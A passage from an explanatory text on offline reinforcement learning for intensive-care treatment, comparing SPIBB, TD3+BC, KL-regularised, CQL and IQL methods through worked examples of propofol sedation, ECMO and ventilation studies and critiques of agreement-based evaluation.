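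For the invented patient, suppose the reward is the true score, but neither of the two recorded patients on the high dose came to harm, so the algorithm wrongly values that dose at 0. Suppose also that an hour earlier the doctor could either give a different drug, which leads to a score of −15, or wait and then choose a propofol dose. Rewards are not discounted.

- **Clipping after training:** During training, waiting gets a value of 0, because the high dose appears to be available afterwards. The policy therefore waits. The limit then blocks the high dose, and the patient gets the low dose, for a score of −25.
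- **Restricting the Bellman update:** Waiting gets a value of −25, because the low dose is the best one permitted. The policy gives the other drug and scores −15.

Clipping afterwards blocks the overrated treatment but not the earlier decisions that lead towards it.

### Falling back on clinicians' frequencies

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed SPIBB, which follows existing practice where there are few records. If a treatment has fewer than N records in a state, SPIBB keeps its probability under the behaviour policy. It gives all the remaining probability to the treatment with the highest estimated value among those with at least N records. A variant lets the policy use a treatment with fewer than N records less often than clinicians did, but never more often.

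With records of 100 patients like the invented one and a threshold of 10, the high dose keeps its 2%. If the reward is the true score, the low dose gets the other 98%, and the average true score is:

0.98 × (−25) + 0.02 × (−60) = −25.7

This is a clear improvement on the clinicians' −30.1. If the reward is seizure burden, the 98% goes to the medium dose. The average seizure burden then falls by about half, from the clinicians' 20.8 to 9.8, but the average true score is −30.6, so patients do slightly worse than under the clinicians.

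SPIBB comes with a mathematical guarantee. With high probability, the new policy will earn nearly as much reward as the old one, or more. The guarantee covers only the reward, and it requires a very large number of records for every treatment that the policy may use more often than clinicians did:

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × log(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)

V is the largest possible return, ζ (zeta) the acceptable loss, S the number of states, A the number of treatments and δ (delta) the acceptable chance of failure. The AI Clinician had about 750 states, 25 treatments, a largest possible return of 100 and a discount factor of 0.99. The formula requires about 4 billion records of a treatment in a single state for an acceptable loss of 10 points and a 5% chance of failure.

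Worst-case formulas often require far more data than a method needs in practice. In small simulated problems, Laroche and colleagues found that SPIBB outperformed competing methods both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. A follow-up, *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), used a threshold of 10 because it offered the best compromise in experiments. At such thresholds, the evidence for safety comes from those experiments rather than the proof. The proof also assumes that the old policy is known, but a hospital has to estimate it from records.

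### Children on life support

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar et al., 2026) applies SPIBB's rule to extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body when the heart or lungs fail. The records covered 78 children for an average of 80 hours each.

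Each hour, the policy increases, decreases or leaves unchanged each of four controls: the blood flow through the machine, its oxygen flow, its oxygen concentration and the ventilator's oxygen concentration. The reward rises when measurements such as blood pressure and lactate move towards ranges that physicians chose. It also falls by 5 to 10 points when an assessment shows neurological injury, and rises by 5 for recovery.

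To measure support, the researchers sorted the hours of training data into 100 clusters of similar patient states. In each cluster they counted how often clinicians had increased, decreased or left alone each control. They tried thresholds of 5, 10 and 15. In the Bellman update, they replaced the value of the best action in the next state with:

V(s′) = Σ π_b(a | s′) · Q(s′, a) + p · max Q(s′, a)

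The sum covers actions below the threshold, each weighted by π_b, how often clinicians chose it. The maximum covers only actions that meet the threshold, and p is the share of clinicians' choices that went to those actions. An overrated rare action can therefore raise the value only in proportion to how often clinicians used it.

Suppose that in a cluster of 42 recorded hours, clinicians left a control alone 36 times, increased it 5 times and decreased it once. At a threshold of 5, increasing the control is a supported action. If that action has the highest estimated value, the policy will choose it 98% of the time, compared with 12% for clinicians. At a threshold of 10, the action is no longer supported, so the policy chooses it 12% of the time, as clinicians did, and mostly leaves the control alone.

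Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues compared their method with unrestricted learning and with a model that imitates clinicians. They estimated each policy's value from the records, measured how often its preferred action differed from the clinician's, and combined the two measures into a balance score.

| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −0.18 | 68% | 0.47 |
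| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% | 0.50 |
| Threshold 5 | −3.04 | 20% | 0.65 |
| Threshold 10 | −3.56 | 11% | 0.63 |
| Threshold 15 | −3.56 | 9% | 0.63 |

At a threshold of 5, the balance score was 38% higher than with unrestricted learning, and disagreement was 71% lower. The policy kept about 31% of unrestricted learning's estimated gain over imitation. The rest of that gain may not have been real, because the evaluation also relies on guesses about the value of actions that clinicians rarely took.

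The measure of support is weaker than it looks because the hours in a cluster could come from very few children. Each training set contained about 52 children, so a cluster held about 42 hours on average. Five consecutive hours from one child would meet the lowest threshold.

The researchers also counted support separately for each control, so the policy can combine four ordinary changes in a way no clinician has. Because the actions are hourly changes, a series of permitted increases could add up to an extreme setting. The patient's state includes the current settings, but the method assigns every state to its nearest cluster, even a state unlike any in the records.

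The estimated values cover only about the next 11 hours, because the algorithm starts from the immediate reward and adds one hour in each of ten updates. An action that contributed to a brain injury diagnosed two days later would seem harmless unless it also worsened the child's measurements within those hours.

### Whether agreement can show safety

The balance score is the harmonic mean of estimated value and agreement with clinicians:

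S = 2VA / (V + A)

V is the estimated value and A is the agreement, each rescaled so that the worst result in the comparison scores 0 and the best scores 1. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. The restricted policy had a lower estimated value and higher agreement than the unrestricted one, so the whole 38% improvement comes from agreement, which the method enforces. The score is evidence that the restriction worked as intended, but not that it made treatment safer.

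When clinicians treat patients well, a policy's agreement with them is some evidence that it is safe, because a policy close to theirs is unlikely to do much worse. Measuring agreement cannot detect a harm that clinicians also cause. If a hospital routinely sedated seizure patients too deeply, a policy that did the same would score well on agreement, and one that used lighter doses would score badly.

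An average over all hours can also hide the decisions that matter most. Clinicians usually leave ECMO controls alone from hour to hour, so a policy that never changed anything would agree with them most of the time, but it would not respond when a child's condition suddenly worsened. To test safety, researchers would need to measure harm, such as brain injuries, or at least ask specialists to review the hours when the policy and clinicians disagreed. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues state that neither estimated value nor agreement establishes clinical safety, and they call for prospective testing and review by ECMO clinicians.

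### Who sets the limit, and which patients it fails

In most of these studies, researchers chose the limits, with varying input from clinicians. A count threshold determines which treatments a patient can receive, so whoever sets it must weigh the harm of allowing a dangerous dose against the harm of blocking a necessary one. The balance differs between drugs and can also depend on the severity of the illness. A specialist might accept a strict limit on propofol for mild seizures but a loose one for status epilepticus. Limits taken from records also reflect local habits, so the same patient could have different permitted doses in two hospitals.

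Patients with unusual needs are the most likely to do worse. Two of Lee and colleagues' policies never used high oxygen concentrations or large breaths, because their reward penalised both. Among simulated patients who ended with blood oxygen saturation below 95%, saturation fell by an average of 1.2 percentage points under one policy and 1.9 under the other, compared with 0.5 under the model that imitated clinicians. These averages probably rest on few patients. Only 0.3% of patients under the worse policy ended below 95%, which would be about six people if the comparison used the study's test set. But the result makes medical sense, because some patients with failing lungs need settings that would harm others.

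SPIBB handles rare patients more cautiously, by copying clinicians when no treatment has enough support in the data. However, it copies what they did for the whole cluster, so a rare patient grouped with 40 ordinary ones would get the treatment clinicians gave the ordinary patients.

Handing such cases to a doctor, as Desman and colleagues propose for insulin doses above 10 units, works only if the doctor knows when to step in. GLUCOSE learned from capped doses, so it would probably recommend 10 units for both a patient who needs 10 and one who needs 20.

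## Penalising departures from clinicians' decisions

An action limit still allows a policy to give every patient the most extreme dose within the limit. Behaviour regularisation instead penalises the policy during training, and the penalty grows as the policy departs further from what clinicians did. The policy then departs only where the estimated gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

### The actor, the critic and the recorded dose

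Q-learning can compare 25 dose bands one by one, but not every combination of exact doses of several drugs, because there are infinitely many. Actor-critic methods avoid this problem by training two kinds of neural network. The *critic* estimates action values, and the *actor* is the policy, which takes a patient's state and outputs a dose.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took an existing actor-critic algorithm called TD3 and added behaviour cloning (BC), which is training to imitate recorded actions. On hospital records, the resulting algorithm, TD3+BC, repeats four steps:

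1. It draws a batch of records, each with a state, the clinician's dose, the reward and the next state.
2. The actor proposes a dose for the next state, and two critics estimate its value. The algorithm takes the lower estimate, discounts it and adds the reward.
3. It adjusts both critics so that their estimates for the clinician's dose move towards that total.
4. It adjusts the actor to reduce the following loss, averaged over the records:

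Loss = −λ · Q(s, π(s)) + (π(s) − a)²

Here π(s) is the actor's dose and a is the clinician's. The first term falls as the critic's estimate rises. The second is the squared distance between the two doses, so doubling the distance quadruples the penalty.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that taking the lower of two estimates reduces overestimation. But both critics learn from the same records, so both can overrate a dose that those records barely cover. The imitation term keeps the actor near doses whose values the critics can estimate reliably. Unlike clipping a finished policy, the term also helps stop inflated values from spreading to earlier decisions, because the actor supplies the doses in step 2.

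A simple case shows how far the penalty lets a dose move. Suppose clinicians gave similar patients an average dose of m, and the critic's estimate rises by k points for each extra unit. The loss is then lowest at:

dose = m + λk/2

If clinicians gave an average of 1 mg of propofol per kilogram per hour and λ is 0.1, the actor converges to 1.5 mg/kg/h when k is 10 and 3 mg/kg/h when k is 40. The actor converges to the same dose for a given k whether the estimated benefit is real, an extrapolation error, or an improvement in a proxy that does not help the patient.

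Fujimoto and Gu set the weight λ by dividing a chosen number, α, by the average size of the action values:

λ = α / average |Q|

This step keeps the balance from depending on the units of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes k 100 times larger and λ 100 times smaller, so the dose stays at 1.5. A larger α means weaker imitation.

The squared distance pulls the actor towards the average recorded dose, even if nobody gave that dose. If half the clinicians gave no propofol and the other half gave 2 milligrams, the penalty is smallest at 1 milligram.

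### Where the penalty works

On simulated walking and running robots, TD3+BC scored a total of 979 across 15 sets of recorded data, compared with 595 for pure imitation. Without the imitation term, the algorithm did badly except on some of the data from random movements. Setting α to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but results worsened on some tasks at 1, which favours imitation, and at 4, which favours reward. Researchers can find a good value for a robot by trying several, but they cannot do that with patients.

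Fujimoto and Gu scored each robot on the reward they had trained it with, so their experiments tested the penalty only against extrapolation error. They also found that policies trained offline were erratic. A policy with a reasonable average could still do very badly in one of its ten test runs, and they saw this as a reason to doubt offline training in safety-critical settings.

The penalty has also worked well in a medical task where the reward was close to the real goal. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) used TD3+BC to dose insulin for diabetes, outside intensive care. In a simulator, the learned policy did better than the data-generating policy on every measure except glucose variability, which stayed within acceptable bounds. But the penalty was not the only safeguard, since a separate calculator set the mealtime doses and a safety rule switched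 the policy off when glucose was about to fall too low.

When the reward is right but clinicians' habits are poor, the penalty keeps the policy too close to those habits. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with an artificial task in which the best action is (0, 0) but the recorded actions cluster around (2, 2). Three versions of the penalty left the policy between the two. With Fujimoto and Gu's default α of 2.5, the loss is lowest at about (1.6, 1.6), a fifth of the way to the best action. Similarly, in a hospital that habitually sedated patients too deeply, a policy trained with a perfect reward would lower the doses, but not by enough.

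### Penalising changes in probability

TD3+BC outputs a single dose for each state. When a policy instead gives each dose a probability, researchers often measure its departure from clinicians with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(a | s) · log( π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) )

The sum runs over all doses, and π_b is the behaviour policy. The divergence is zero if the policy matches clinicians exactly. A policy that always gives a dose clinicians chose half the time has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.7. If clinicians chose that dose only 2% of the time, the divergence is log 50, or about 3.9.

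Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence. A larger β means a stronger penalty, whereas a larger α in TD3+BC means a weaker one. For a single decision, the best policy has an exact formula:

π*(a | s) = π_b(a | s) · exp( r(s, a) / β ) / Z

The resulting probability of each dose is the clinicians' probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z, the sum of these products over all doses, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that this has the same mathematical form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

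*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy π, rearranging the terms turns the penalised objective into:

β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first part does not depend on the policy. The second subtracts an amount that is zero only when π equals π*, so every other policy scores lower. For a series of decisions, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the immediate reward with the action value, which includes the penalties at later steps.

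The formula assigns zero probability to any dose that clinicians never chose, however high its estimated value. It protects less well against doses they chose rarely. A rare dose becomes more likely than a common one once its advantage in reward exceeds β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the common dose's frequency to the rare dose's. If clinicians chose one dose 2% of the time and another 50% of the time, the ratio is 25, so the rare dose needs an advantage of about 3.2β.

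A KL penalty also requires an estimate of how often clinicians choose each dose in each state, while TD3+BC needs only the dose they gave. Fujimoto and Gu see no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of distance over another. Both penalties apply to the doses, but some methods also penalise a policy for leading patients into states that are rare in the records.

### The invented patient under a KL penalty

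The formula gives exact results for the invented seizure patient, for whom a high propofol dose stops all seizures but does the most harm. The table compares a policy rewarded only for reducing seizure burden with one rewarded for the true score, which also counts harm from sedation. The first row shows the clinicians' policy, which an infinitely strong penalty would produce.

| Penalty strength β | High-dose share, burden reward | Seizure burden, burden reward | True score, burden reward | True score, correct reward |
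|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (clinicians) | 2% | 20.8 | −30.1 | −30.1 |
| 20 | 5% | 16.1 | −29.9 | −28.2 |
| 10 | 10% | 13.0 | −31.5 | −27.2 |
| 5 | 30% | 8.4 | −38.3 | −26.1 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.0 | −60.0 | −25.0 |

At β = 20, the burden-only policy is about level with clinicians. It leaves fewer patients untreated, which helps, but gives more patients the medium and high doses. At β = 5, it is clearly worse than clinicians because 30% of patients receive the high dose. The penalty limits how far the policy is optimised for the wrong goal but does not correct that goal. Even at the best penalty strength, a β of about 35, the policy improves on clinicians by only 0.4 points.

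Weakening the penalty helps at every step with the correct reward but soon does harm with the burden reward. Seizure burden falls steadily in both cases, so a researcher who sees only the burden cannot tell them apart. Choosing β by how well the policy controls seizures would therefore lead to the weakest penalty and the deepest sedation.

Extrapolation error can also overcome the penalty. Suppose the reward is the true score, but the only two recorded patients on the high dose happened to avoid harm, so the algorithm estimates that dose's value as 0 instead of −60. At β = 20, the policy gives the high dose to 8% of patients, and the true score is −30.6. At β = 5, the policy gives it to 83%, and the true score falls to −54.2.

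### Earlier work on sedation and ventilation

Medical researchers combined imitation with reward before TD3+BC. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation*, Wang, He and colleagues (2018) trained an actor to choose combinations of drugs for patients in MIMIC-III. The reward was +15 for survival and −15 for death, and a second training signal favoured matching the doctors' prescriptions. They argued for using both because imitation alone would copy doctors' mistakes and reward alone might lead to treatments far from anything doctors prescribe. They estimated that their method would reduce hospital mortality by 4.4%.

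Yu, Ren and Dong (2020), in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied a similar idea to two decisions made every ten minutes: whether to take a patient off the ventilator, and which of four propofol levels to give. The actor maximised:

J = (1 − ε) · J_RL − ε · J_SL

J_RL is the expected reward, J_SL is the error in predicting the clinician's action, and ε sets the balance between them. The reward was based on stable vital signs and progress towards coming off the ventilator.

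For propofol, the policy matched the clinician's level 41.5% of the time, as often as a version without the imitation term, but its misses were smaller, with an average squared error of 2.49 instead of 3.10. For ventilation, both versions matched clinicians more than 99% of the time. A rule that always kept the current ventilator status would probably have scored almost as well, because that status was included in the patient's state and rarely changes within ten minutes.

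Yu and colleagues concluded that staying closer to clinicians' decisions improves the effect of treatment, but they measured only the closeness. Frost and colleagues list the study among those evaluated only retrospectively.

*Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2021) trained a sedation policy without an imitation penalty. The policy chose exact doses of propofol and fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. The reward function favoured keeping blood pressure and a sedation score within target ranges, and subtracted a small amount for each unit of drug. The discount factor was 0.001, so a reward one hour later counted for a thousandth of an immediate one, and training gave almost no weight to delayed harm.

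All 1,757 patients in that study survived. Yu and colleagues had also excluded patients who were not discharged from intensive care. Such records cannot show which sedation patterns precede death, and adding an imitation penalty does not supply that information.

### Two goals under the same penalty

Romero-Hernández and Camara used TD3+BC to train both of their sedation policies, one that aimed only to reduce pain and one that also aimed to reduce deaths. They suspected that a policy trained without a penalty for death might favour treatment that lowers reported pain in hospital but is associated with death after discharge.

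Their 47,144 stays came from 30,087 adults. Each hour, the policies chose doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. To combine related drugs, the researchers converted opioid doses to oral morphine equivalents and benzodiazepine doses to midazolam equivalents. They deleted recorded doses above the 99th percentile.

A single hour's measurements show little about how a patient has been changing. The researchers therefore used a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the stay and updates it every hour with new measurements and doses. They trained it to predict the next hour's measurements and whether the patient would die, giving the second prediction a weight of 0.2. Both policies used the network's summary as their state.

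The reward at hour t was:

r = −w_pain · pain / (T · maximum pain) − w_death · death

T is the length of the stay in hours, and the death term applies only at the last hour. Over a whole stay, the first term adds up to the patient's average pain on a scale from 0 to 1. The death weight was zero for the pain-only policy and ten times the pain weight for the joint policy.

Discounting lowered that ratio, so survival counted for less relative to pain. With γ = 0.99 per hour, at the start of a ten-day stay the penalty for death is worth about 0.9 instead of 10, and the worst possible pain throughout the stay is worth about 0.4 instead of 1. The ratio is therefore about two instead of ten.

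Both policies used α = 2.0, but the penalty for departing from clinicians' doses probably restrained them to different degrees. TD3+BC sets λ, the weight on the action values, by dividing α by their average size, and adding a penalty for death makes that size larger. If pain lowers the return by 0.2 points on average and 15% of patients die, then, ignoring discounting, the average value goes from −0.2 to −1.7 and λ shrinks to about an eighth of what it was. The same expected pain relief then moves the joint policy's dose about an eighth as far from the clinician's. Some of the difference between the two policies may therefore come from stronger imitation rather than from the reward for survival.

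The researchers tested the policies on a fifth of the stays, about 9,400, with no patient appearing in both the training and test data. For each stay they calculated an agreement score, defined as one minus the average gap between the policy's dose and the clinician's, with each gap divided by the largest dose of that drug in the test data. By this measure, both policies agreed closely with clinicians on average, but dividing by the largest dose makes ordinary gaps look small. For example, if the largest propofol dose is 5 units, a policy that recommends 2 units when the clinician gave 1 scores 80% despite doubling the dose.

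The policies differed most in patients with many other illnesses. As the number and severity of these illnesses rose, the pain-only policy moved towards aggressive treatment dominated by opioids. The joint policy gave opioids more sparingly and relied mainly on steadier use of propofol. Such patients are a minority, so large departures from clinicians' decisions in their treatment barely lower average agreement.

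Mortality was higher in stays where clinicians' doses were closer to those of the pain-only policy, and lower in stays where they were closer to those of the joint policy. The researchers describe the effects as modest. They measured them with rank correlations, which show whether patients with higher agreement tend to rank higher or lower on the outcome. Agreement on propofol accounted for most of the joint policy's link with survival.

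Romero-Hernández and Camara note that earlier studies associated balanced opioid and propofol regimens with shorter stays and better ventilation outcomes than sedation that relied mainly on opioids. This makes the joint policy's pattern medically plausible, though these outcomes do not measure survival.

### What agreement with a policy can show

Researchers often argue for a learned policy by comparing mortality with how closely clinicians' decisions matched the policy's recommendations. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, which the paper presented as a sign that the policy was valid. Researchers call this plot a U-curve because mortality tends to rise on both sides of zero.

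Riachi and colleagues point out that a policy of never treating anyone produces a similar curve. Under that policy, the gap equals the clinician's dose, and clinicians give larger doses to sicker patients, who die more often. Gottesman and colleagues had raised the problem in 2018, using random and no-treatment policies for comparison, but the method stayed in use. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*, a sepsis study from 2023, again reported as its result that mortality was lowest at a gap of zero.

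Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi made a related argument in *Reinforcement Learning Approach to Sedation and Delirium Management*, reporting that physicians who agreed with their policy were 29% more likely to keep sedation within the target range. However, their detailed results show a gap of about that size between the clinicians' recorded performance and the policy's estimated performance, which is a different comparison.

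Confounding by severity could produce both of Romero-Hernández and Camara's correlations, even though they have opposite signs. Suppose 100 patients receive an opioid that has no effect on survival, and the state does not include enough information to tell who is dying. Twenty patients are dying, and clinicians give them high doses for comfort. They report little pain, and all of them die. The other 80 receive low doses and report more pain, and 8 of them die.

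A pain-only policy trained on these records would recommend high doses for everyone. It would agree with clinicians on 20 patients, all of whom died, so agreement would be associated with higher mortality. A joint policy would recommend low doses and agree with clinicians on the group in which only 10% died. Agreement with this policy would be associated with survival, although changing the dose would save nobody. Testing on new patients from the same hospital would give the same result, because clinicians there treat dying patients the same way.

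The real correlations are not adjusted for severity. Romero-Hernández and Camara found that the pain-only policy followed the dosing typical of patients with many illnesses, while the joint policy moved away from it. Since such patients die more often anyway, this difference alone would push the two correlations in the directions observed.

Another result suggests that the correlations are a poor measure of what the policies would achieve. Agreement with the joint policy was more strongly correlated with lower pain than agreement with the pain-only policy was. If the correlations reflected the effects of treatment, the policy trained only to reduce pain should have done at least as well on pain. A simpler explanation is that healthier patients needed less treatment and had less pain.

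Training the state to predict death may reduce this confounding, because it encourages the network to separate patients by prognosis, so the critic can compare doses among patients at similar risk. But the network also receives earlier doses as input. If clinicians gave more opioids after deciding that a patient was dying, those doses help to predict death, and the state then mixes the patient's illness with the clinicians' response to it.

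It also means that the pain-only policy's inputs carried information about which patients were likely to die, even though its reward did not include death. The policy could therefore dose those patients differently if that lowered reported pain. The experiment tests the effect of removing survival from the reward alone, not from the whole system.

Survival is also an imperfect reward. *medR* points out that a robust patient may survive poor care while a very sick one dies despite good care, so an algorithm can credit or blame treatments that made no difference. In its experiments, a policy trained only on mortality agreed less with the treatment of survivors than policies trained on other rewards did. This comparison again measures agreement and has the same weakness, but misplaced credit or blame is a problem for any study that learns from one outcome per stay.

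The difference in recommended doses is more certain than the difference in mortality, because it describes the policies themselves. With the same type of penalty and the same α, changing the reward changed how the policies would treat the most complex patients, although both policies still had high average agreement with clinicians. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and say they reflect associations, not causes. If the opposite correlations remained in existing records after excluding patients on comfort care and comparing only patients with similar predicted risks of death, severity would be a less likely cause.

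## Lowering the estimated value of rarely tried treatments

Conservative value estimation changes the critic, rather than penalising the policy as TD3+BC and the KL method do. It lowers the action values of treatments that clinicians rarely gave, and the policy can then choose whichever treatment has the highest value.

### The size of the deduction

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, conservative Q-learning (CQL). Ordinary Q-learning moves each action value towards a target, y, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. CQL adds a second part to the loss. For a single state:

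Loss = α · [ Σ μ(a | s) · Q(s, a) − Σ π_b(a | s) · Q(s, a) ] + ½ · Σ π_b(a | s) · (Q(s, a) − y(s, a))²

The sums run over all treatments, π_b is the behaviour policy, and μ is a distribution that determines which treatments to penalise. The first sum lowers values in proportion to μ, and the second raises them in proportion to how often clinicians gave each treatment. The last part pulls each value towards its target, more strongly for common treatments because they have more records.

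In a table of states and treatments, each value can move independently, so the loss is lowest where its slope with respect to every value is zero:

α · (μ − π_b) + π_b · (Q − y) = 0

Dividing by π_b and rearranging gives:

Q = y − α · (μ / π_b − 1)

A treatment's estimated value falls if μ gives it more probability than clinicians did, and rises a little if μ gives it less. The deduction recurs at every update, so the value of an early decision also includes the deductions from later ones. If the average deduction per step is d, the total over a long stay approaches d/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This total is 4d for γ = 0.75 and 100d for γ = 0.99.

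Kumar and colleagues proved that, when μ is the policy itself and α is large enough to outweigh sampling error, the policy's estimated value will probably be no higher than its true value. The guarantee applies to the average over the treatments the policy might choose, so the estimates for individual treatments can still be too high. Like SPIBB's guarantee, it doesn't cover harms that the reward leaves out.

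They also showed that CQL amounts to maximising reward minus a penalty for departing from clinicians' choices. This penalty rises much faster than the KL divergence as doses become rarer. For a policy that always gives the same dose, the penalty before multiplying by α is 1 if clinicians chose that dose half the time, close to the KL divergence of 0.7. If clinicians chose it 2% of the time, the penalty is 49 and the KL divergence only 3.9.

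Kumar and colleagues mostly set μ proportional to exp(Q), which concentrates the penalty on the treatments that currently look best. This version needs no separate model of clinicians' behaviour, because the second sum is calculated from the recorded treatments. It worked well on video games, where the score is the real goal. Trained on 1% of the recorded play of the game Q*bert, CQL scored about 14,000, while the better of two earlier methods scored 384.

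The formula is undefined for treatments that clinicians never gave, because it divides by zero. If each treatment's value were stored separately in a table, the values of these treatments would fall without limit. A neural network estimates values for similar treatments together, so the size of the fall is hard to predict. In *IntelliLung*, a study of mechanical ventilation, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that an algorithm may overestimate the value of such treatments and choose them despite this kind of penalty. Their six ventilator settings allowed 26,880 combinations, but clinicians had used only 1,870, so the researchers removed the rest.

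### The invented patient under CQL

Suppose the reward for the invented seizure patient is the negative of the seizure burden, μ assigns each of the four doses a probability of 25%, and α is 1.

| Propofol dose | Clinicians' choice | Original value | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | −40 | −0.25 | −40.25 |
| Low | 50% | −20 | +0.50 | −19.50 |
| Medium | 28% | −10 | +0.11 | −9.89 |
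| High | 2% | 0 | −11.50 | −11.50 |

The high dose no longer has the highest estimated value, so the policy picks the medium dose, with a true score of −30. A rule excluding doses that make up less than 5% of clinicians' choices gave the same result.

This protection depends entirely on clinicians rarely giving the high dose. If they had over-sedated such patients 20% of the time, the deduction for the high dose would be only 0.25/0.20 − 1 = 0.25, and the policy would choose it even though it would be just as harmful. With μ proportional to exp(Q), the deduction is about 12.6 if clinicians give the high dose 2% of the time and 4.0 if they give it 20% of the time, and the policy again avoids the dose in the first case and chooses it in the second. CQL discourages rare treatments, whether or not they are harmful, and does almost nothing to discourage harmful treatments that are common.

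CQL was designed to address extrapolation error, but α = 1 would not be enough here. If the reward is the true score and the only two recorded patients on the high dose were unharmed, the high dose's estimated value is 0. With α = 1 and uniform μ, that value falls to −11.5, still well above the low dose's −24.5. The policy switches to the low dose once α exceeds about 2.1.

Raising α has a different effect when the reward is seizure burden. The policy picks the medium dose for any α between about 0.9 and 25. Above that it picks the low dose, but only because that dose is the most common, as also happens with a strict BCQ threshold.

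### The lower of two critics

A milder precaution, which TD3+BC also uses, is to train two critics and use the lower of their two estimates. If each critic is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low, independently of the other, the lower estimate is 5 points too low on average. This offsets the tendency to pick treatments whose estimated values are too high by chance.

It does not help with errors that both critics share. Both would learn a value of about +100 for the aggressive sepsis treatment that all six patients survived.

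Kumar and colleagues tested larger groups of critics on a simulated hopping robot. On one dataset, the lowest of two critics' estimates was 3.7 million points too high, and the lowest of 20 was still 24,000 points too high. CQL's estimate was 43 points too low. Yousuf and colleagues used a refinement called EDAC, which adds a loss term to make the critics differ more, so that their disagreement is a better indicator of where the records contain few examples.

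### Learning only from recorded doses

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, took another approach. In Q-learning, overrated treatments enter the target when the algorithm searches for the best treatment in the next state. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) replaces that search with a state value, V(s), which it learns from recorded treatments alone by minimising:

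Loss = w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²

The weight w is τ if the recorded treatment is worth more than V(s), and 1 − τ if it is worth less. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the treatments clinicians gave. At τ = 0.9, treatments worth more than V(s) count nine times as heavily as those worth less, which moves V(s) towards the value of the best recorded treatment. V(s) approaches that value as τ approaches 1.

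For the invented patient with the seizure-burden reward, V is −20.8 at τ = 0.5, −17.5 at τ = 0.7 and −12.7 at τ = 0.9. The high dose has a value of 0 but raises V only slightly, because few patients received it. Overestimating the value of a rarely given dose therefore distorts earlier decisions less than it would in Q-learning.

The final policy has less protection. IQL trains it to imitate recorded treatments, weighting each by exp((Q − V)/β). This gives the same formula as the KL penalty in the previous section, so at β = 5 the invented patient still has a 30% chance of getting the high dose. IQL also cannot correct for luck in the records, so if neither patient on the high dose came to harm, it learns that the dose is harmless.

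On simulated robots, IQL roughly matched CQL at walking and running, did better in mazes, and trained about four times as fast. *medR* used IQL to choose dialysis flow rates because it handles exact doses.

### DeepVent

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2023) used CQL to train DeepVent, an intensive-care ventilation policy, on MIMIC-III. Every four hours, for up to 72 hours, DeepVent chose one of seven levels for each of three ventilator settings: breath volume, oxygen concentration and PEEP, the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. The reward was +1 if the patient survived 90 days and −1 otherwise, plus a small amount at each step based on the change in a modified APACHE II score.

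The researchers estimated the policy's value with fitted Q evaluation, which trains a separate critic on the records to predict a fixed policy's return. DeepVent scored 0.743, a model that imitated physicians 0.572, and the physicians themselves 0.502. If the reward for survival is not discounted, 0.502 corresponds to a survival rate of 75% and 0.743 to 87%. Adjusting three ventilator settings would then have prevented nearly half of all deaths, which is hard to believe. Unlike DeepVent's own critic, the evaluating critic does not lower its estimates for rare treatments, so it can overrate them.

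Training used a discount factor of 0.75, so for a patient ventilated for the full 72 hours, survival counted for less than 1% of its full value at the first decision. Early choices therefore depended mostly on changes in the APACHE II score, a proxy reward.

The comparison with a double deep Q-network (DDQN) gives better evidence for CQL. DDQN is a form of Q-learning that uses two networks to reduce overestimation but has no conservative penalty. Its average estimated value was above 1, the highest possible return, while DeepVent's was below 1. The same was true among the roughly 25% of patients who had at least one measurement in the top or bottom 1% when ventilation began. DeepVent's average estimates were therefore possible, but they could still be far too high.

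DeepVent and DDQN also chose different settings. DeepVent mostly chose breaths of 5 to 7.5 millilitres per kilogram, within the range of 4 to 8 that Kondrup and colleagues cite as usually best. It mostly set PEEP at 0 to 5 centimetres of water, where treatment commonly starts. DDQN often chose breaths above 15 millilitres per kilogram, which earlier research had linked to lung injury and death. Breaths that large would have been dangerous for most patients, so avoiding them is a real advantage for CQL.

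It is less clear that DeepVent's settings were right for each patient. They barely changed for patients with extreme measurements. Kondrup and colleagues took this as a sign of safety, but some of those patients may have needed unusual settings. The study estimated the policy's value and examined the pattern of its settings, but did not measure the outcomes of patients treated by it.

### ConformalDQN

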